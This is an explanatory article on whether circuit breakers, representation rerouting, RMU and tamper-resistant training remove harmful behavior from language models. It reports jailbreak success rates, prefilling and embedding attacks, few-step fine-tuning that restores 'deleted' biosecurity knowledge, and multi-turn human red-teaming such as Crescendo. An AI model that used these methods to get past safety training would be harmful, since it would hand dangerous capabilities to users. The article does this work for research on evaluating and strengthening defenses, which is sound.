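# When tests disagree about whether training removed a harmful behavior: circuit breakers, representation rerouting and tamper-resistant training

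## What a claim of removal says and what the tests measure

Large language models are trained to continue text. Their training text includes material on fraud, weapons and other subjects that developers do not want the models to pass on, so developers then train them to decline harmful requests. Since 2024, several research groups have published methods meant to go further and remove the harmful behavior, or the knowledge behind it, from the model. Tests of these methods have given conflicting results about whether they succeed.

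Tests of representation rerouting (RR) clearly disagree. RR is one of the circuit breakers, a family of defenses that disrupt the internal states that lead a model to harmful output. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) applied RR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model whose weights Meta has published, and attacked it with six kinds of adversarial prompt. The most successful kind drew harmful answers to 7.5 percent of the requests. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the same model with the same defense, training it further on new data in five different ways. Afterward the model complied, on average, with 84.8 percent of a fixed set of attack prompts, compared with 72.5 percent for the plain Llama model after the same fine-tuning.

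*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most 16 fine-tuning updates, on 128 examples or fewer, brought back knowledge that RR and several similar methods had seemed to delete. Someone who had seen only the prompt tests would conclude that the behavior was gone, but after seeing the fine-tuning tests would suspect that it had been there all along.

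### Refusal, suppression and removal

Refusal training is the usual safeguard. After a model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus, the developer trains it further on examples of how it should answer people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does much the same, but trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that such training often gives a model a refusal mechanism, which identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

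Refusal training only has to make a refusal more likely, so the model may still be able to produce the harmful answer. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around the refusal. According to Zou and colleagues, jailbreaks work because refusal training adds internal states that lead to a refusal but leaves the harmful states accessible to anyone who gets past the refusal states. The harmful behavior is suppressed, meaning that it no longer appears in normal use, but what produces it is still in the model and the behavior can come back.

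To claim that training removed a behavior is to claim that the model no longer has the behavior, or the knowledge behind it, so no ordinary intervention can bring it back. "Ordinary" needs a limit, because a person with enough data and computing power can teach a model almost anything. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers willing to use a significant fraction of the computation used in the model's original training, since those attackers could train a model without safeguards.

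In the circuit-breaker paper, Zou and colleagues write that their method makes models safer by removing "intrinsic model hazards", which they define as the models' "ability to produce harmful outputs". They contrast this with adversarial training, which patches a model against particular attacks, and with input filters, which keep attacks from reaching it. Under their definition, a model that could still produce harmful outputs but was no longer inclined to would not have had its hazards removed. However, their evidence consists of counts of harmful answers under ten conditions, none of which involves further training of the weights, and they restrict the claim to single-turn conversations.

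A stricter standard exists. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use "unlearning" (training intended to delete specific knowledge from a model) for several goals that carry different guarantees, and that the word should keep its older, exact meaning. Let D be the training data and F the part that the model should forget. Let Θ′ be the model after unlearning and Θ_R a model trained from scratch on D without F. Training involves chance, so each procedure yields a distribution of possible models, written L. Unlearning succeeds when

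Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ,

that is, when the two distributions lie within a stated tolerance τ of each other under some stated measure of distance. By this standard a refusal proves nothing, and neither does a wrong answer. Yoon and colleagues place circuit breakers among the methods that obfuscate internal representations, which make a model unreliable on chosen inputs without making it match a retrained one.

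The standard fits personal records or copyrighted books better than harmful compliance. Nobody can list the documents that gave a model its ability to help with a crime, and what counts as harmful is a policy decision. Someone judging a circuit breaker therefore has to rely mostly on indirect evidence, most importantly whether a modest intervention brings the behavior back.

### Disposition and knowledge

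A defense may claim to remove a disposition, which is the model's readiness to comply with harmful requests, or it may claim to remove a body of knowledge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct mostly refuses harmful requests but still has hazardous knowledge. When Zou and colleagues gave it harmful requests with no attack, it complied with 12.4 percent. Tamirisa and colleagues found that it correctly answered 70.5 percent of a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity hazards, where guessing would score 25 percent. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) hoped to produce a model that lacks such knowledge, so that a jailbreak would gain an attacker little even if the model complied.

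Researchers measure the disposition by attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of harmful requests with which a model complies under a given attack. Many of them take the requests from HarmBench, for which Mazeika and colleagues wrote 510 behaviors that would break laws or widely held norms, 400 of them in text alone and 110 involving an image. The topics run from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and copyright violation. For a behavior y, an attack method generates N test cases x₁ to x_N. The target model f completes each one, and a classifier c assigns 1 to a completion that exhibits the behavior and 0 to one that does not. Then

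ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y).

Small choices in how the ASR is measured can change it. Under older metrics, which searched the reply for fixed phrases, the length of the completion alone could change the ASR by up to 30 percent, so Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length at 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They also checked whether classifiers could correctly classify a reply that opens with a refusal and then complies.

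An ASR means little without the name of the attack. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that HarmBench covers attacks through the prompt but not changes to the weights. HarmBench's requests and classifier work just as well after other interventions, though, which is how the same metric could yield under 8 percent in one laboratory and 84.8 percent in another.

The usual measure of knowledge is accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, while Tamirisa and colleagues count 3,668. Because a public test could not contain the dangerous facts themselves, the questions cover precursors, neighbors and components of them. As a check, Li and colleagues kept back 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive to publish.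 Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is fair evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for dangerous knowledge, at least in biology.

The evaluator scores a model by which of the letters A to D it rates most probable. A refusal in words therefore does not lower the score, so a model that declines most harmful requests can still reach 70 percent. A low score is more informative than a high one. A model near 25 percent probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, as Li and colleagues argue, while a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine its facts into a working plan.

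Even a score at chance doesn't show that training removed the knowledge, because a model may contain knowledge that doesn't show up in its answers. Yoon and colleagues therefore treat WMDP as a measure of capability suppression. Che and colleagues' results with RR give this view some support. Training with RR to delete biology knowledge lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on the biology questions from 70 percent to 26 percent. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28 percent, but the best attack on the model's activations or weights raised it to 66 percent.

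Overwriting a model's weights with noise would produce perfect results on both safety measures, because the model would comply with no requests and retain no knowledge, but it would also make the model useless. Researchers therefore also report utility scores, most often on MT-Bench and MMLU. MT-Bench tests conversation over several turns, and a second language model grades each reply from 1 to 10. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports that strong models used as graders agree with human judges more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as human experts agree with one another. MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) describes it as having about 14,000 four-option questions, at levels from high school to professional exams.

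RR does well by this standard, scoring 8.00 on MT-Bench against 8.05 for the undefended Llama model. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues designed to survive fine-tuning, lowered the score from 8.1 to 6.3 in their refusal experiment. A small average loss can also hide a large loss in particular subjects. Li and colleagues' unlearning method lowered one model's overall MMLU accuracy only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent, but accuracy dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to what they wanted to delete.

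Attackers also need the model to remain useful, and an attack can damage a model so badly that it agrees to every request but can't give useful answers. For each attack, Hossain and colleagues therefore report the most harmful setting among those that reduce the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth of its original value.

### Text, internal vectors and weights

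Finally, tests differ in what the tester may change. A model converts each token of the prompt into a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. It passes these vectors through a series of layers, each of which computes new vectors called activations. It then produces probabilities for the next token. The weights are the stored numbers that determine how each layer computes its activations.

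A prompt test changes only the input text. An embedding-space test optimizes the vectors that represent the input tokens, including vectors that match no real text, and related tests alter the activations in later layers. A fine-tuning test trains the weights further, on harmful or harmless data, and then measures whether the behavior returns. Che et al. and Hossain et al. use "tampering" for changes to either a model's weights or its internal activations, while Tamirisa et al. use it only for changes to the weights, so "tamper-resistant" may cover fewer kinds of attack in one paper than in another.

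A user's access to a model depends on how the developer releases it. A person using a hosted model, through a website or a programming interface (API), sends text and receives text. Li and colleagues assume that such a user may also see the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens, but never its activations. Some providers give users more access. In 2024, some hosted models let users write the opening words of the model's reply, which is an effective way to get past a refusal. Some companies also offer fine-tuning as a service, where the customer supplies data and the provider changes the weights on its own machines. The provider can still screen that data, filter the model's output, or close the account.

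Anyone who downloads open weights or obtains a leaked copy has all three kinds of access and works out of the developer's sight. Hossain and colleagues conclude that only defenses built in before release can help open-weight models, because the developer cannot enforce anything afterward. A threat model states such assumptions about an attacker's access, resources and goals. Whether 84.8 percent after fine-tuning is alarming or irrelevant depends on the threat model, since a hosted model with no fine-tuning service does not face that attack unless its weights leak.

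### Four claims

"The behavior is gone" can mean any of four things, and each asks for more than the one before it.

1. It does not happen in normal use. Plain requests, with no attack, draw refusals or harmless answers. Suppression is enough to make this true, and a few hundred requests give a reasonable check. The RR version of Llama complied with 1.2 percent of them.

2. No prompt brings it out. The claim covers every text that a user could send, long conversations included, and a tester can only sample. Che and colleagues note that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so the worst behavior that a prompt test finds is only a lower bound on the worst that prompts can elicit.

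3. No cheap change to the model brings it back. This needs a price: how many training steps, on what data, with how much of the model's usefulness left at the end. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models, versions with RR and TAR among them, and for every one they found at least one form of tampering that made it far more harmful and left its general ability largely intact. Evidence for this claim does not automatically cover prompts. Tamirisa and colleagues, whose method aims at it, left jailbreak prompts out of their threat model.

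4. It is not there. This is a statement about the contents of the model, whatever anyone does to it, and a failed attack supports it only as far as the attack was a good one. A comparison with a model that never trained on the material would be more direct evidence. It requires an exact list of what to leave out, and for a frontier model it means paying for the original training again.

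## Reading the training method for what it could have removed

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a number called the loss, which the developer computes on chosen examples. The loss and the examples together determine what training pushes the model toward. A defense will probably do well on a test that measures roughly what its loss measured, but it can do well on other tests only as a side effect. RR's loss concerns the internal states of the model as its developer releases it, while TAR's concerns the model after an attacker has fine-tuned it. Before running any tests, a careful reader of the two methods could therefore have guessed roughly which ones each would struggle with.

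### How representation rerouting works

Zou and colleagues train on a circuit-breaker set, which contains text that puts the model into harmful internal states, and a retain set, which contains text on which the model should work as before. To build the circuit-breaker set, they had a language model without safeguards write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They discarded anything worded too much like HarmBench's requests, so that the later tests would use unfamiliar requests. The retain set consists of ordinary instructional conversations and XSTest, a collection meant to test whether a model refuses too much. For Llama-3, which already had effective refusal training, they added examples of refusals.

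Because of its refusal training, Llama-3 tends to move into states that lead to a refusal when it reads a harmful request, so the harmful states that circuit breakers are meant to disrupt may never appear. The training set therefore includes harmful answers with the requests removed. The model then reads a harmful answer already under way, with no request to refuse, which resembles its situation after a successful jailbreak. Including these examples lowered the average attack success rate over six attacks from 5.8 percent to 2.5 percent. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6 percent, but also made the model less capable.

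The loss has two parts. Let h₀(x) be the original model's internal state at some layer when it reads a text x, and let h(x) be the state of the model in training at the same layer. For harmful text, the rerouting loss is

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))), where cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Before training, the two models are identical, so the cosine is 1. Training lowers it until the new state is orthogonal to the old one. The loss stops falling there because ReLU replaces negative values with 0. Without ReLU, training would continue toward −1, where the new state is the old one with its sign reversed. The method applies this loss to the tokens of both the user's text and the model's.

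For text in the retain set, the loss is the ordinary distance between the two states:

L_retain = ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖.

This is zero only if the state has not changed in direction or length. The total loss is c_s · L_reroute + c_r · L_retain, and the two weights change during training. At step t of T, c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T, where α is 10 for Llama-3 and 5 for Mistral-7B, the other chat model in the experiments. Training lasts 150 steps, so for Llama-3 the weights are as follows.

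| Point in training | Weight on rerouting (c_s) | Weight on retaining (c_r) |
|---|---|---|
| Start (t = 0) | α = 10 | 0 |
| Middle (t = 75) | 3α/4 = 7.5 | α/4 = 2.5 |
| End (t = 150) | α/2 = 5 | α/2 = 5 |

The weights always add up to α. Early training mostly disrupts harmful states, and later training puts more weight on repairing the damage to everything else. A low weight on retaining does little harm at the start, because the two models still agree and the retain loss is close to zero. The weights are equal at the end, but the two losses can still affect training by different amounts, because one is a cosine, which cannot exceed 1, and the other is a distance, which can be any size.

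Circuit-breaker training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each weight matrix W fixed, learns two much thinner matrices B and A, and adds their product, so the layer computes with W + BA. It uses LoRA because this made training more stable and preserved more of the model's ability. The adapters are in all linear layers from layer 0 through layer 20, and the loss is computed at layers 10 and 20. Training takes 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Afterward, the layers above 20 still have their original weights, and the earlier matrices differ from the originals only by a low-rank term. Whatever the original training stored in the later layers is still there, although those layers now receive scrambled input on harmful text.

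### The random target of RMU

RR developed out of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the unlearning method associated with the WMDP benchmark. Like RR, RMU has one loss for text to forget and another that holds the states on other text in place, but it gives the forgotten states a specific target. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), training pushes the state of every token in the text to forget toward one fixed vector c·u, where u is a random unit vector and c is a positive constant. In the notation above, the forget loss penalizes the distance ‖h(x) − c·u‖. RR specifies only the direction that a harmful state must leave, so the state may end up in any direction orthogonal to it.

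Zou and colleagues compared the two losses. RMU's constant needs extensive tuning, and on Llama-3 its loss failed to converge. A variant that drew a new random vector with positive entries at every step did converge, but it left an average ASR of 9.7 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the cosine loss. On Mistral, RMU's loss reduced the average ASR further than the cosine loss did, to 2.8 percent compared with 7.0 percent, but the model trained with it scored 7.1 on MT-Bench rather than 7.5. These results favor the cosine loss for its stability and for preserving ability, but they are not evidence that it erases more.

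The random vector is unrelated to biology or computer security. According to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), RMU disturbs the activations in a small window of layers regardless of the features they carry. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random vector with one that represents truthfulness inside the model. The resulting models gave more truthful answers on a separate benchmark, and the unlearning still worked. A method that can send hazardous states toward an unrelated concept looks more like redirection than erasure, although the experiment does not rule out some erasure.

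Li and colleagues looked for the knowledge inside the model. They first published their method as CUT, with a target built from the difference between the model's states when told it is a novice and when told it is an expert. After training, they fitted linear classifiers to each layer's activations to predict the right answers to half of the WMDP questions, then tested them on the other half. Accuracy was only slightly better than chance at every layer. This is stronger evidence than a low WMDP score, which reflects only the model's answers. However, the test covers only the activations that the released weights produce, not those that slightly different weights would produce. Linear classifiers can also miss knowledge that the activations encode in a nonlinear form.

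### What changed inside the model

To see whether the training had the intended effect, Zou and colleagues supplied Llama-3 with the opening words of a harmful answer and compared its states with and without RR. The states barely differed at layer 5, but the cosine similarity between them fell sharply from layer 10, the first layer to which the loss had been applied. The drop began while the model was still reading the supplied words. In many cases the state vectors also became much longer, although no term in the rerouting loss refers to length. In another example, the length grew at layer 20 but hardly at layer 10.

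The disruption sometimes started later. When one word in the opening supplied to Mistral had a disguised spelling, the cosines decreased only slightly, and the lengths in the later layers rose sharply only after the model had begun to write. The paper describes it as common under attack for the model to start on harmful content and then switch to meaningless text. RR thus seems to be a learned reaction to harmful content, which the model has to detect in some form before the reaction can start.

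How well the reaction generalizes depends on the training examples. In one experiment, the circuit-breaker set was divided into six categories of harm, and a separate model was trained on each category and tested on all six. Each model did best on its own category. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities protected against other categories better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. If RR had deleted a general ability to produce harmful text, the choice of category should have mattered less.

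A further experiment in the same paper shows more plainly that a low ASR doesn't establish removal. It left the model's weights alone and trained a probe, a classifier that reads the model's activations, to tell the circuit-breaker set from the retain set. The probe checks each token as the model writes, and if it flags one, the system stops the answer and substitutes a refusal. The paper tested a linear probe and a small neural network. For a fair comparison, it set the threshold so that the probes would block about as many harmless requests as RR did. For Llama-3, that rate was 6.2 percent of a sample of real conversations, up from 2.2 percent for the undefended model.

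Across five settings, from plain requests to an attack on the input embeddings, Llama-3's average ASR was 32.6 percent with refusal training alone, 9.0 percent with the linear probe, 6.8 percent with the network probe and 3.1 percent with RR. For Mistral the figures were 80.6, 19.0, 14.3 and 11.2 percent, and the network probe did better than RR in two of the five settings.

The probe removes nothing from the model, since switching it off restores the original. The network probe still achieved almost 90 percent of RR's reduction in ASR on Llama-3 and about 95 percent of it on Mistral. A large drop in ASR under these attacks can therefore occur without removing anything from the model. The comparison somewhat overstates the probes' effectiveness because the attackers did not know about them and did not optimize against them, as Zou and colleagues point out.

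### How TAR trains against an attacker

TAR is designed to resist an attacker who has the weights and fine-tunes them, which RR's loss does not account for. It has two phases. In the first, the developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. For refusal, Tamirisa and colleagues relied on the refusal training that Llama-3-8B-Instruct already had. For hazardous knowledge, they used Random Mapping, a method related to RMU. It assigns each token a fixed random vector and trains the model so that, on hazardous text, the token's hidden state aligns with that vector in every layer. A second loss term preserves the model's ordinary ability to predict text.

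The second phase builds in the resistance. Each round has three steps:

1. Starting from the current weights θ, simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful data for 64 steps. This gives attacked weights θ′.
2. Measure on held-out data how far the attacked model falls short of the safe behavior that the developer wants, and compute the gradient of that loss, which is the direction in which changing the weights would raise it fastest.
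3. Return to θ and update it with this gradient and with the gradient of a retain loss.

The researchers call the simulated attack the inner loop and the update to θ the outer loop. They ran 750 outer steps for knowledge and 100 for refusal. Written as one objective, the method minimizes

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ),

where E is the average over the simulated attacks and the two λs are weights. The tamper-resistance loss L_TR applies only to the attacked model. For this reason the initial safeguard is necessary, because nothing else in the objective makes the model safe before an attack.

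An exact version of step 2 would be far too expensive. Write the attacked weights as θ′ = θ + Δ(θ), where Δ is the total change that the attack makes. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the starting weights is

(I + ∂Δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇L_TR(θ′),

where I is the identity matrix. The term ∂Δ/∂θ describes how a small change in any starting weight would alter the outcome of all 64 updates, and the model has billions of weights. Tamirisa and colleagues drop the term and apply the gradient found at θ′ directly to θ, as if the attack would make the same change wherever it started. This first-order approximation comes from meta-learning, a family of methods that train a model to be a good starting point for later training. TAR uses the technique for the opposite purpose and looks for a starting point from which the attacker's training goes badly. To get more out of each run, the researchers also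 compute the loss at intermediate points along the 64 steps, so that one simulated attack stands in for several of different lengths.

The choice of L_TR turned out to matter a great deal. An attacker who fine-tunes a model on hazardous text lowers its cross-entropy, which is −log p(v) for the correct next token v. An obvious defense is to train the model so that this number is high after the attack. When the researchers tried it, the attacker's loss was very high in the first few steps but low in the later ones. The defense had only delayed the attacker. They had better results with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible tokens:

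H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum is log 128,256, or about 11.76. Cross-entropy is then also 11.76, whichever token is correct. A model that is confident in the wrong token also has high cross-entropy, but its entropy is low. Maximizing entropy therefore requires the attacked model to have no useful preference among tokens, whereas a few updates might correct a wrong preference. During this training, the attacker's loss became high throughout the simulated run. The researchers say they aimed to flatten the loss at a high value instead of raising only its starting point. They support the choice of entropy with experiments but do not prove that it must work better.

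For refusal, tamper-resistant training uses a different outer loss. The simulated attacker trains on harmful answers, and the outer step then applies the DPO loss to the attacked model, which rewards it for still preferring a refusal over a harmful answer. The attacker's loss may fall, because the outer loss targets only what the model prefers after the attack.

The retain loss combines ordinary next-token prediction on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's states and those it had at the end of the first phase. In the first release of TAR, however, the general instruction data in the retain set contained a significant amount of hazardous material, so part of the training worked against the rest. This left the released model vulnerable to certain inputs, a weakness that disappeared when the researchers cleaned the data and trained new models. Shifting the balance between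 the two losses by raising λ_TR from 1 to 4 improved resistance to fine-tuning but lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects from 62.5 to 54.7 percent.

TAR's protection depends on the attacks it simulates. An earlier version did not simulate an attacker who trains first on harmless data and then on hazardous data. After a longer test attack that combined the two kinds of data, that version's accuracy on the biosecurity questions was 58.7 percent. Adding such an attacker to the training lowered it to 29.7 percent. The length of the inner loop also matters, since in runs with 8, 16, 32 and 64 inner steps, more steps kept the attacker's loss high for longer. The protection extended well beyond the simulated 64 steps, to attacks of several hundred. But longer simulations need more compute, and even at 64 steps the training occupied eight graphics processors.

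When TAR kept hazardous knowledge out of reach after an attack, the attacked model also did poorly on general questions. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because the attacker has to keep the model useful. But a legitimate user whose fine-tuning data happened to include some hazardous biology would see the same drop in performance. Another defense, SEAM, is explicitly designed to cause such damage. Its training loss compares the direction of harmful training updates with that of useful ones, according to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026).

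### What the two objectives leave open

RR's loss measures only the activations of the model with its current weights. It does not measure what they would be after even one further update, so a fine-tuning test examines something the training never controlled. RR might still have passed if disrupting the states had also happened to destroy what produced them. There is no reason to expect that from the loss, and Che and colleagues recovered most of the biology knowledge after RR training, which indicates that it did not happen.

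The loss gives much better grounds for confidence against prompts. Zou and colleagues argue that a harmful answer depends on the same internal states whatever attack led to it, so a defense that disrupts those states need not anticipate the attack. This depends on every route to a harmful answer passing through states similar to those in the circuit-breaker set. The low ASRs suggest that this is roughly true for ordinary prompts, but the disguised word and the results by category suggest that the similarity does not extend to every harmful answer. An attacker who can set the input vectors freely is better able to search for states unlike those in the set.

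The situation is nearly reversed with TAR. Its objective covers a model's behavior after certain fine-tuning runs, and Tamirisa and colleagues found its resistance uneven against attacks unlike the simulated ones, such as fine-tuning with adapters or at some unfamiliar learning rates. The training did not cover prompts, and as a result the refusal version complied with 31.4 percent of a set of attack prompts before any tampering, compared with 14.7 percent for the plain Llama model and 1.4 percent for RR. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest combining tamper-resistance training with a safeguard like RR in future work.

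Neither loss measures whether the knowledge is absent. For RR, suppose the numbers in each internal state come in pairs, and every pair (a, b) is replaced with (−b, a). The new state is orthogonal to the old one for every input, so the rerouting loss is exactly zero. Yet the change loses no information, and anyone who knew about it could reverse it. There is no reason to think that RR learns this particular scrambling, and a real model's scrambling may well lose information, but the loss would be equally low whether or not it did.

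In one experiment, the TAR researchers ran the second phase without the initial safeguard. The resulting model answered 47.3 percent of the biosecurity questions correctly before any attack, far above chance, so it clearly still had some of the knowledge. After the fine-tuning attacks, its average score was 35.5 percent, almost the same as the full method's 35.2 percent. A model can therefore do well on TAR's measure of tamper resistance while still containing knowledge that is evident without any attack.

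Even a loss that measured whether harmful knowledge was absent would not show that the model resists relearning it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model whose internal states reveal nothing about a task can still relearn it quickly. The speed depends on how the model's outputs respond to changes in its weights, which can differ greatly between two models whose internal states reveal equally little. How far better training could prevent this relearning is unsettled. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that longer tamper-resistance training, or training against more varied attacks, might produce sturdier defenses, but that methods applied after the original training may be fundamentally limited in how deeply they can remove some kinds of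 knowledge.

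## Testing with prompts

RR's training loss gives more reason to expect it to work against prompts than against any other kind of attack, and most of the evidence for RR in 2024 came from prompt tests. These tests are the easiest to run on a hosted model, since the tester only has to send text and read the replies. The tester takes a fixed set of harmful requests, applies a suite of attacks to each, has an automatic judge label the replies, and checks the labels by hand.

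### The 2024 results

Zou and colleagues tested RR on 240 HarmBench requests, leaving out those about copyright. They had chosen their training settings using a separate set of HarmBench requests. For the test, they sent the plain requests and then attacked the models in nine ways. HarmBench's classifier judged the replies, and the researchers checked its verdicts. The table gives the ASR in percent for each model with refusal training alone and after RR.

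| Attack | What the tester controls | Llama-3 | Llama-3 with RR | Mistral | Mistral with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain request | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
| Manual | Text, from jailbreaks written by people | 8.3 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 6.8 |
| AutoDAN | Text, refined by an evolutionary search | 3.7 | 0.0 | 93.4 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T | Text, developed against another model | 17.4 | 2.1 | 85.8 | 17.5 |
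| PAIR | Text, rewritten by a second language model | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| GCG | Text, found with the model's gradients | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| Multilingual | Text, translated into six languages | 19.3 | 3.5 | 34.1 | 7.3 |
| Prefilling | Text and the opening words of the reply | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
| Input embedding | Input vectors | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
| RepE | Activations | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
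| Average | | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |

The average attack success rate fell by 90 percent for Llama-3 and by 87 percent for Mistral. Llama-3's average score on six general benchmarks fell slightly, from 68.8 to 68.3, and Mistral's did not change.

The average mixes attacks that need very different access. Six of them change only the text of the request. These include GCG, which needs the model's weights to compute but produces a string that anyone could type. Prefilling requires control over the start of the reply. The last two attacks change numbers inside the model, and Zou and colleagues included them as worst-case assumptions about an attacker. The six text attacks had an average success rate of about 19 percent on plain Llama-3 and 2.6 percent after RR. More than two thirds of the fall in Llama-3's overall average comes from the other three attacks, which no one could carry out by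 typing a request. Greater access did not always make an attack stronger. On Mistral with RR, the text attacks averaged about 11 percent and the other three about 9 percent.

Testing with several kinds of attack can reveal a defense that has learned to resist only one. Zou and colleagues also tested R2D2, a version of Mistral trained against GCG. GCG succeeded against it only 7.8 percent of the time, less often than against RR, but TAP-T succeeded 68.7 percent of the time.

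Independent testers got similar numbers with automated attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) ran six such attacks on Llama-3 with RR. The best, PAIR, succeeded on 5.4 percent of the same 240 requests, and at least one of the six succeeded on 8.3 percent. The combined rate is a better guide than an average because an attacker who fails with one method can try another.

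### Judges and repeated attempts

The choice of judge can greatly change a result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models. Attacks that used languages with little training data had an average ASR of 96.0 percent when the judge searched replies for keywords, and 2.7 percent when a language model scored the replies using the instructions from StrongREJECT, a published scoring method. A keyword judge looks for common refusal phrases, so it counts a confused or irrelevant reply without them as a successful attack. It would be a poor choice for testing RR, which often produces meaningless text with no refusal when it disrupts a reply.

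Zou and colleagues made a reasonable choice in using the HarmBench judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automatic judges on the same replies, which people had already labeled. The HarmBench judge performed well, though JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each, did best. But good judges still need checking. When Li, Han and colleagues used GPT-4o with HarmBench's instructions, it missed no harmful reply in the sample they checked, but it often counted replies as harmful when they answered only part of the request or had nothing to do with it, so they counted an automated attack as successful only when a person agreed.

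The number of attempts matters as well. If a request has probability p of drawing a harmful answer on one try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one harmful answer in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a single try succeeds 2 percent of the time, at least one of a hundred tries will succeed about 87 percent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each request without rewording it, and the attack success rate reached 50 percent even under the stricter judge. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving every attack the same number of replies and reporting how failures accumulate over repeated use.

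### Conversations of several turns

Zou and colleagues limited their claim to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one reply, but people who use chat models often send several. Li, Han and colleagues brought in experienced red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They had only a chat window, so they could not see the model's internals or output probabilities, or write the opening of its reply. Each had up to 30 minutes per harmful request. If the first person only partly succeeded, a second started afresh, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o judged at least one reply in the conversation harmful.

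The red-teamers got harmful answers from Llama-3 with RR on 51.7 percent of the requests, compared with 8.3 percent for the six automated attacks combined. Their successful attacks took 13.9 minutes on average. GPT-4o rejected about 12 percent of the successes against RR that human reviewers had approved, so the red-teamers' success rate would have been higher with human review alone.

Cygnet, a Llama-3 model in which Zou and colleagues combined RR with other controls on internal states, did worse. Every text attack on it had failed in their tests, but the red-teamers succeeded on 70.4 percent of the requests. The two tests of Cygnet may have used different system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text), so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, Cygnet had the better automated results of the two defenses and did worse against the red-teamers.

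This study covers only defended models, so it does not show how much protection RR still gave compared with plain Llama-3. It also does not separate the effect of using several turns from the effect of human ingenuity, although more than 90 percent of the successful attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3 with and without representation rerouting (RR) against Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocuous questions and builds gradually on the model's own replies. A language model carried out the attack, making 20 attempts at each of ten harmful requests, with up to ten turns per attempt. Against Llama-3 with RR, 54.2 percent of attempts succeeded, only slightly fewer than against plain Llama-3. The figure is rough because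 a language model also scored the attempts and sometimes departed from the researchers' definition of success, but the same scorer judged both models.

To find out why, the researchers carried out five successful attacks by hand and studied the model's internal states. They trained a classifier to tell RR's states on the circuit-breaker set from its states on the retain set, and it was right on 99.9 percent of held-out single-turn examples. They then applied it to the final, harmful answer of each conversation. The classifier usually labeled many more of the answer's tokens harmful when the model was given only the last exchange than when it was also given the earlier turns, even though the answer was the same.

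Zou and colleagues had argued that a harmful answer depends on the same internal states whatever attack led to it. In these conversations, the states instead lay closer to those of the harmless training text. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole conversation into a single message, the states barely changed and the attack generally still worked, so the number of turns does not fully explain the difference. The single-message version is impractical because the attacker would have to write the model's side of the conversation, but it suggests that the context around the answer is what matters. Five conversations are a small sample, and the researchers offer this only as a possible explanation.

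### Attackers who adapt to the defense

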